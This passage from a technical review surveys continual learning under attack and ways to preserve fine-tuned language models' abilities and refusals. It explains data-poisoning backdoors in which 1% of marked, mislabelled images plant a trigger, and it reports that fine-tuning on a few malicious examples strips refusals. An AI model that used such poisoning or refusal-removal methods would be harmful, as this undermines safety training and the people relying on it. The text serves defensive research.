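Without an attack, all four MNIST networks scored about 84 at detecting unfamiliar images. Under attack, the three methods that need less computation mostly rejected familiar images and kept unfamiliar ones. An engineer who sends uncertain images to a person for review would then be sending mostly familiar ones.

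HMC held up much better. On MNIST it still detected attacks better than chance, although Feng and colleagues summarise the results by saying that all methods failed. This is some evidence that a better posterior makes uncertainty estimates harder to manipulate. However, the table does not include an ordinary network, so it can't show how much of this resistance comes from having a posterior at all.

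The HMC result also has a weakness. According to the appendix, the sampler used 10,000 training images, drew 100 samples after a warm-up of 100, and reached about 96% test accuracy. The main table lists 99.3%, so it is unclear which network the attacks targeted. The network had about 100,000 weights, so such a short run may have explored only a small part of the posterior.

### Do the theorem and the attacks conflict?

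The theorem applies to infinitely wide networks with an exact posterior, and it describes the slope at the original image. Feng and colleagues attacked finite networks with approximate posteriors and moved the images well away from the originals. They say they dispute the experiments offered in support of the theory, but not the theory itself.

The experimental claims do conflict. Feng and colleagues seem to have rerun the code of the 2020 version, not the experiments behind Bortolussi and colleagues' later table, which used a smaller $\epsilon$, so the later figures have not been directly refuted. But the later experiments still averaged the gradients of sampled networks, which is a weaker attack than attacking the average prediction. When Feng and colleagues attacked the average prediction, they saw no Bayesian advantage at smaller values of $\epsilon$. The 86.4% therefore more likely reflects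 the weaker attack than real robustness.

The theorem also gives little reason to expect robustness from most penalty methods in continual learning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) predicts with a single setting of the weights, so there are no opposing gradients to cancel out. Variational continual learning averages predictions over sampled networks, but after a long stream of data these networks barely differ, so it should behave like an ordinary network under attack.

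### Attacks on continual learners

*Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) comes closest to comparing penalties under attack. It reports tests on eight continual learning methods trained on MNIST, with 20 runs each. Three of the methods are penalties (EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence), and they were tested in the task- and domain-incremental settings. Only iCaRL, which replays stored examples, was tested in the class-incremental setting.

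The table gives domain-incremental results, in per cent, for attacks that aim to cause any wrong answer. Deep generative replay trains a second model to imitate the old data.

| Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 78.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Online EWC | 78.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 66.3 | 0.1 | 16.4 |
| Deep generative replay | 96.3 | 1.0 | 18.8 |

The paper's captions describe the values measured under attack as reductions in accuracy. If that were right, FGSM would have had no effect on EWC, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that every method is highly vulnerable. The values are more likely the accuracy that remained after the attack, in which case iCaRL's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 0.5% under FGSM and to 3.7% under PGD.

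The task-incremental figures are harder to interpret because some of them equal the accuracy without an attack. Whether they are losses or remaining accuracy, EWC and synaptic intelligence have nearly equal figures under PGD, at 63.1 and 62.8. In the domain-incremental test, synaptic intelligence kept more accuracy under PGD despite starting lower. These results therefore provide no evidence that a penalty with a Bayesian derivation protects against attack. They do not test the benefit of a posterior, though, because both methods predict with a single setting of the weights, and Benzing showed that synaptic intelligence also approximates a form of the Fisher information.

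The study also found that older tasks were easier to attack than recent ones. Partial forgetting could explain this. Suppose that just after a network learns a task, the correct label leads by 4 points in its raw scores. An attack that can cut the lead by 3 points fails. If later training reduces the lead to 2, the network still classifies the unaltered image correctly, but the same attack succeeds. Average accuracy and backward transfer would not detect this loss, so a network can appear to remember a task while becoming easier to attack on it.

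### Poisoned data in later tasks

A continual learner keeps accepting new training data, which gives an attacker another opportunity to attack. Umer, Dawson and Polikar showed in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) that poisoned data can compromise a network trained with EWC. In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021), Umer and Polikar extended the attack to other methods and made the poison invisible to people.

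The researchers trained networks on five tasks of rotated digits. The first task's training data were clean, but in each later task, 1% of the images carried a faint mark and a false label. At test time, they put the same mark on images from the first task. Accuracy on that task fell from 88.2% to 9.7% with EWC, from 87.1% to 9.7% with online EWC, and from 88.3% to 11.1% with synaptic intelligence. On the other four tasks, which they tested without the mark, accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point.

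Umer and Polikar call this targeted forgetting, but the experiment establishes a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer. It does not show that the network lost its knowledge of the first task, because the attacked images carried the mark and the comparison images did not. The network may still classify unmarked images from the first task correctly. The backdoor is still a serious failure, and routine tests on unmarked data would probably miss it.

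Bayes' rule offers no obvious defence, because it multiplies the old posterior by the likelihood of each new batch, whatever its source. The mark used pixels that are normally black. Clean data do not constrain the first-layer weights attached to those pixels, so EWC leaves those weights free to change.

Poison that makes up 1% of the data can provide nearly all the evidence about those weights. Suppose each task has 60,000 images, 600 of which carry the mark, and each marked image adds 0.01 to the precision of a weight that starts at 0 with a precision of 1. After one task, the weight has moved $6/7$ (86%) of the way to the attacker's target value. After four tasks, it has moved $24/25$ (96%) of the way. No clean image pulls it back, and every update increases the penalty for unlearning the false association.

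The methods for data streams that change over time would help only partly. A robust likelihood gives less weight to an isolated unusual label, but the poisoned labels are consistent, so they look like a real pattern. Gradual forgetting would let the backdoor fade once the poisoning stopped, but what the model learned from clean data in the same period would fade too.

Replay makes the attack somewhat harder, because a network that regularly trains on clean imitations of the first task can resist marked images from unrelated tasks. Umer and Polikar overcame this resistance by adding marked images from the first task itself to the later training data. Accuracy with deep generative replay then fell from 95.5% to 11.6%. The attacker needs examples of the target task, but replay alone does not stop the attack.

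### Adversarial training

According to Feng and colleagues, only adversarial training has given lasting protection against attacks of standard strength. It generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In continual learning, however, a network trained to resist attacks on its first task may lose that resistance while learning the next.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, combined adversarial training with task-aware data augmentation and reported better resistance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Neither requires a posterior. Both address inputs altered at test time, which is a different problem from poisoned training data.

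Researchers have also combined adversarial training with Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues report that errors in the attack code of one 2021 method raised the measured accuracy of an HMC network on Fashion-MNIST to 40%, when they would expect about 6% from a correct attack. Their more basic objection is that adversarial training replaces the real data with altered data, so the fitted distribution no longer approximates the posterior given the original data. A continual learner that used this distribution as its next prior would carry the change into every later task, and would no longer be doing sequential Bayesian updating on the data it received.

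## Studies of fine-tuned language models

Developers usually adapt a language model by fine-tuning it on a narrower task. This can weaken the model's existing abilities and undo the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. A penalty on changes to the weights is a natural remedy, because developers have the old weights but rarely the old data.

### LoRA and LaLoRA

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as Zheng and colleagues did with their image model. To each frozen weight matrix $W_0$, it adds a trainable correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices:

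$$h=W_0x+BAx.$$

A matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns holds 9 million weights. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, so training changes only 96,000 numbers. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the correction is initially zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

LoRA restricts the form of the change, but it does not distinguish changes that damage old abilities from changes that don't. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, add that distinction with a method called LaLoRA, which makes a Laplace approximation over the LoRA weights alone. This keeps the computation small enough for a single GPU. The method has two stages:

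1. Before fine-tuning, run a few examples of the old abilities through the model and compute the gradient of the loss for every LoRA weight. The squared gradients, added up over batches, give each weight's precision.
2. Fine-tune on the new task with a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$, centred on the LoRA weights' starting values.

This is elastic weight consolidation (EWC) applied to the LoRA weights, and it is Bayesian in the same limited sense.

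Llama's pretraining data are not public, so Sliwa and colleagues substitute three public sets of common-sense questions: WinoGrande (identifying which noun a pronoun refers to), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). By default, the method uses one batch of four examples from each, so 12 examples stand in for trillions of words. Applying Bayes' rule literally would scale the penalty up to the full amount of pretraining data, which would probably leave little room for learning. Sliwa and colleagues instead tune the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$.

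Another difficulty is that $B$ starts at zero, so a small change to $A$ has no effect on the output and the measured precision of $A$ is zero. The penalty then restrains only $B$, although $A$ matters as soon as $B$ moves. If $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, $a$ and $b$, the correction is $bax$. Starting from $a=1, b=0$, moving to $a=1, b=1$ changes the output as much as moving to $a=10, b=0.1$, but the penalty for the second move is 100 times smaller. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by penalising the whole correction $BA$.

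### Learning mathematics without losing common sense

Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for 15 passes. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on the three common-sense sets. They tested plain LoRA and an L2 penalty that restrains every LoRA weight equally. They also tested MIGU, which updates only the weights tied to large layer outputs, and MiLoRA, which starts the correction in the directions that contribute least to the original weight matrix. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs.

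| Method | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 ± 0.9 | 24.8 ± 0.7 |
| LaLoRA, λ = 1 | 62.7 ± 0.1 | 26.2 ± 1.2 |
| LaLoRA, λ = 1,000 | 64.9 ± 0.1 | 24.0 ± 1.7 |
| LaLoRA, λ = 100,000 | 65.7 ± 0.3 | 24.9 ± 0.9 |
| LaLoRA, λ = 1,000,000 | 65.9 ± 0.1 | 22.3 ± 0.9 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.0005 | 63.3 ± 0.4 | 24.8 ± 1.4 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.01 | 65.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 2.3 |
| MIGU, best setting | 63.8 ± 0.3 | 25.3 ± 1.1 |
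| MiLoRA | 62.3 ± 0.2 | 23.8 ± 1.2 |

With $\lambda=100{,}000$, LaLoRA kept almost five points more common-sense accuracy than plain LoRA and learned the mathematics equally well. An L2 penalty strong enough to retain as much common-sense accuracy lost nearly six points in mathematics. The two penalties differ only in how they weight each direction, so this is fairly good evidence that the curvature information is useful. Sliwa and colleagues also found that LaLoRA mostly changed weights with low precision, whereas plain LoRA changed all groups about equally.

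The method is not very sensitive to $\lambda$. Common-sense accuracy rose steadily with $\lambda$, while mathematics accuracy showed no clear trend until $\lambda$ reached a million. Results were similar on MATH, a harder set of problems. Plain LoRA ended with 58.8% accuracy on common sense and 7.8% on mathematics, and LaLoRA with $\lambda=250$ ended with 64.0% and 8.1%.

A weakness of the experiment is that it uses the same three datasets to compute the penalty and to measure forgetting. Sliwa and colleagues also tried computing the penalty from one dataset at a time. Using only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge reduced forgetting on all three, though using all three worked best. The benefit therefore extends beyond the dataset used to compute the penalty, but the tests covered only common-sense questions and don't show whether the model kept its ability to program or write French. Retention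 was similar whether the penalty was computed from one, two or three batches per dataset.

The comparison also left out replay, so it does not show whether using the 12 examples to estimate curvature works better than mixing them into the fine-tuning data.

Sliwa and colleagues tried to improve the posterior as well. They describe three approximations of the curvature:

- The diagonal version treats every LoRA weight as independent.
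- A block-diagonal Kronecker version keeps correlations within $A$ and within $B$.
- A block-tridiagonal version adds correlations between $A$ and $B$.

The block-diagonal version did no better than the diagonal one, whereas Kronecker factors clearly helped in Ritter and colleagues' experiments. Sliwa and colleagues' partial explanation is that once $B$ and $A$ are multiplied together, the block-diagonal approximation treats all 16 components of the correction alike, so much of the extra detail is lost. The block-tridiagonal version adds terms that multiply gradients for $A$ by gradients for $B$, but the gradients for $A$ are zero at the starting point, so those terms should be zero too.

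Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish a Laplace approximation along with a model's weights, so that users would not need substitute data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, instead use the original model to generate artificial text. They optimise a prompt so that the text exposes the general knowledge the new task is damaging most, then steer training away from directions that would change the model's response to that text. Across six models and 15 language tasks, they report 3.5% higher average accuracy and 3.7% less forgetting than the best earlier methods. This approach does not use a posterior, but it addresses a limitation of LaLoRA, whose examples are chosen without information about what the new task will damage.

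### Protecting refusals with a penalty

Safety training is unusually easy to lose. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on as few as ten malicious examples. Fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless examples also reduced its refusals.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested whether EWC can prevent this. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked dangerous. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on ordinary tasks and used a second model to judge its answers to three sets of harmful requests.

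The paper compares EWC with two methods that penalise changed outputs. Learning without forgetting keeps the model's last hidden layer close to that of the original model on the new task's data, and needs no safety examples. Dark experience replay stores safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, along with the original model's raw scores for them, and penalises changes in those scores. The table gives percentages after fine-tuning on mathematics or Python code. A graph in the paper shows that harmful answers were less common before fine-tuning.

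| Method | Harmful answers after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful answers after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

EWC reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning on both mathematics and code. After mathematics, however, harmful answers were still too frequent for a developer to accept, and on code, EWC cut the score by more than half. A stronger penalty might have helped on mathematics, where EWC lowered the score by only one point, but the penalty was already too strong on code.

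Both output penalties did much better than EWC. Learning without Forgetting stores no safety data, so replay cannot explain its advantage over EWC. This advantage fits the earlier argument that distances between weights are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Neither output penalty uses a posterior. The study compares one penalty that has a Bayesian derivation with several that do not, so it does not test whether a more accurate posterior would protect refusals better.

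Alssum and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, though they did not test EWC this way. When 10% of the data were harmful, both output penalties kept the rate of harmful answers below 3%. At 20%, the rate rose to 55.6% under learning without forgetting and 3.5% under dark experience replay. However, with 10% harmful data, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0% for learning without forgetting.

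A Fisher penalty can protect refusals only if the Fisher information measures what refusals depend on. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimates it from harmful requests paired with refusals. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the model's refusal behaviour changes by roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i\,(v_i^{\top}\Delta)^2,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in weight space and $s_i$ is the sharpness along each. A move of 0.1 in a direction with sharpness 100 adds 0.5, while a move of 1 in a direction with sharpness 0.01 adds only 0.005. A short fine-tuning run on harmless data can therefore damage refusals more than a long one, if it happens to move along a sharp direction. The formula is the full-matrix version of EWC's penalty, used here to explain the damage.

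Das and colleagues fine-tune Llama 3 with a penalty based on the Fisher information. They split each LoRA update into a part along the directions with the highest Fisher information and a remainder, and penalise the first part more heavily. But they compute the Fisher information from the loss on the new task, whereas a penalty derived from Bayes' rule would use the old data. They justify this choice experimentally and report that even small movements along these directions reduced refusals.

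The full method reduced the loss of alignment by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Besides the Fisher term, it includes a penalty on the remainder and another that keeps the two parts separate. The main experiment adding these components one at a time tested performance on language tasks, so it didn't measure how much the Fisher term contributes to refusals. The reduction is therefore evidence for the combination of penalties rather than for Bayesian updating.

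### Penalties on changed outputs

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly includes a penalty on changed outputs. Training samples answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, gives each a reward $r(x,y)$, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, which researchers call the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

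In 2022, Korbak, Perez and Buckley gave this objective a Bayesian reading. The distribution that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. The objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant, so training is a form of variational inference.

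Suppose the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The better answer's probability rises to 0.88 with $\beta=0.5$, but only to 0.55 with $\beta=5$, because the larger $\beta$ gives the prior more weight.

This posterior is a distribution over answers, not over weights, so it does not record how precisely the old data determined each weight. The reward is also usually a score that a developer chose, not the probability of observed data. Although the objective is Bayesian in form, experiments with it therefore do not test sequential Bayesian updating over weights.

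The penalty also compares the two models only on the prompts used in training. Rudner and colleagues' functional penalty failed on single-head Split-MNIST when it had no inputs from earlier tasks to compare on, so one might expect the same failure here.

Yet divergence on the new task does seem to be related to forgetting on other tasks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that forgetting depended on how far the fine-tuned model had diverged from the original on the new task, not on the training algorithm itself. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate given answers. The researchers suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and so tends to find solutions close to the original. For example, if the model gives two correct answers probabilities of 30%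 and 0.1%, rewarding both will mostly strengthen the first. Supervised fine-tuning on the second would require a much larger change.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting. Across models, methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified a mechanism for the link or tested it on the largest models. The correlation alone does not show that a stronger penalty would prevent forgetting.

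An output penalty can also weight some outputs more heavily than others. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that a uniform divergence penalty was unreliable when the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. If the penalty was too weak, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. The paper's method therefore penalises changes mainly on "safety tokens", the tokens most closely tied to safe behaviour, and lets the rest of the output adapt to the new task. Like weighting by the Fisher information, this concentrates the penalty where change does the most harm, but the weighting does not come from a posterior.

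### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

All the methods so far need the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning, and someone who downloads a model's weights can leave the penalty out. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) try to change the original training so that ordinary fine-tuning does less damage later.

They assume that later fine-tuning will turn the policy $\pi$ into some other policy $Q$ within a limited KL divergence $\rho$ of it. They then look for the $\pi$ whose reward stays highest under the worst such $Q$, and keep the usual penalty for leaving the original model:

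$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Solving the inner problem gives a simple training rule. In place of the average reward for each prompt, the method maximises

$$-\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\kappa}\right],$$

where a smaller $\kappa$ (called λ in the paper) makes training more cautious. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.9. With $\kappa=0.2$, however, the formula gives 0.8 for the steady policy and 0.45 for the erratic one. An erratic policy is risky because later fine-tuning may make its bad answers more common.

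Sabbaghi and colleagues mainly compared the robust method with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that maximises average reward. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or mathematics problems. Graphs show that after fine-tuning, models trained with the robust method refused more often than those trained with GRPO. Scores on the new mathematics task were similar, so the robust model had not kept its refusals simply by learning less.

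GRPO and the robust method each first brought a Qwen model to 73.0% on a set of mathematics problems. After fine-tuning on 25,000 programming examples, the GRPO model scored 42.3% in mathematics and the robust model, with $\kappa=2$, scored 64.5%. Their programming scores were almost equal, at 62.5% and 62.4%. The robust model's mathematics score after fine-tuning was highest at $\kappa=2$, compared with 44.5% at $\kappa=10$ and 54.6% at $\kappa=0.1$. The best $\kappa$ was close to the value that the paper's theory predicts from the spread of rewards and the expected divergence.

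This is robust optimisation, not Bayesian inference. The worst-case $Q$ is proportional to $\pi e^{-r/\kappa}$, which resembles the posterior in Korbak and colleagues' reading with the sign of the reward reversed, but it comes from optimising for the worst case within a fixed distance, not from updating on data. The protection also depends on later training staying within that distance. Most of 48 fine-tuning runs on ordinary data did, and those that went further also lost their general helpfulness, though an attacker who only wants harmful answers might accept that loss.

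### Repeated updates and deployment

None of these studies reports how a penalty performed in a deployed system. Alssum and colleagues imitate a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, using simulated customers and data. Most of the experiments also fine-tune a model only once, whereas a deployed model may be updated for years.

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained a 48-layer language model on seven tasks in sequence and measured how much its internal representations of general mathematics and code inputs had changed by the end. In one version, Wu kept training a single LoRA adapter. In another, Wu trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the model. In a third, Wu froze everything except a large built-in table that the model looks up by short sequences of words.

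Representations of the mathematics inputs changed by 97% with a single LoRA correction and by 64% with merged corrections. In both cases, the change grew with each task. With the table, it reached about 25% after the first task and stayed there, but the model learned new tasks less well and later tasks interfered with earlier ones.

The more the model's representations of a task's inputs changed, the more it tended to forget that task, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Changes in its representations of general inputs predicted forgetting poorly. A developer who monitors only general benchmarks could therefore miss the loss of a specific behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Wu did not test a penalty, so it is still unknown whether LaLoRA or a similar method would stop the changes from accumulating.
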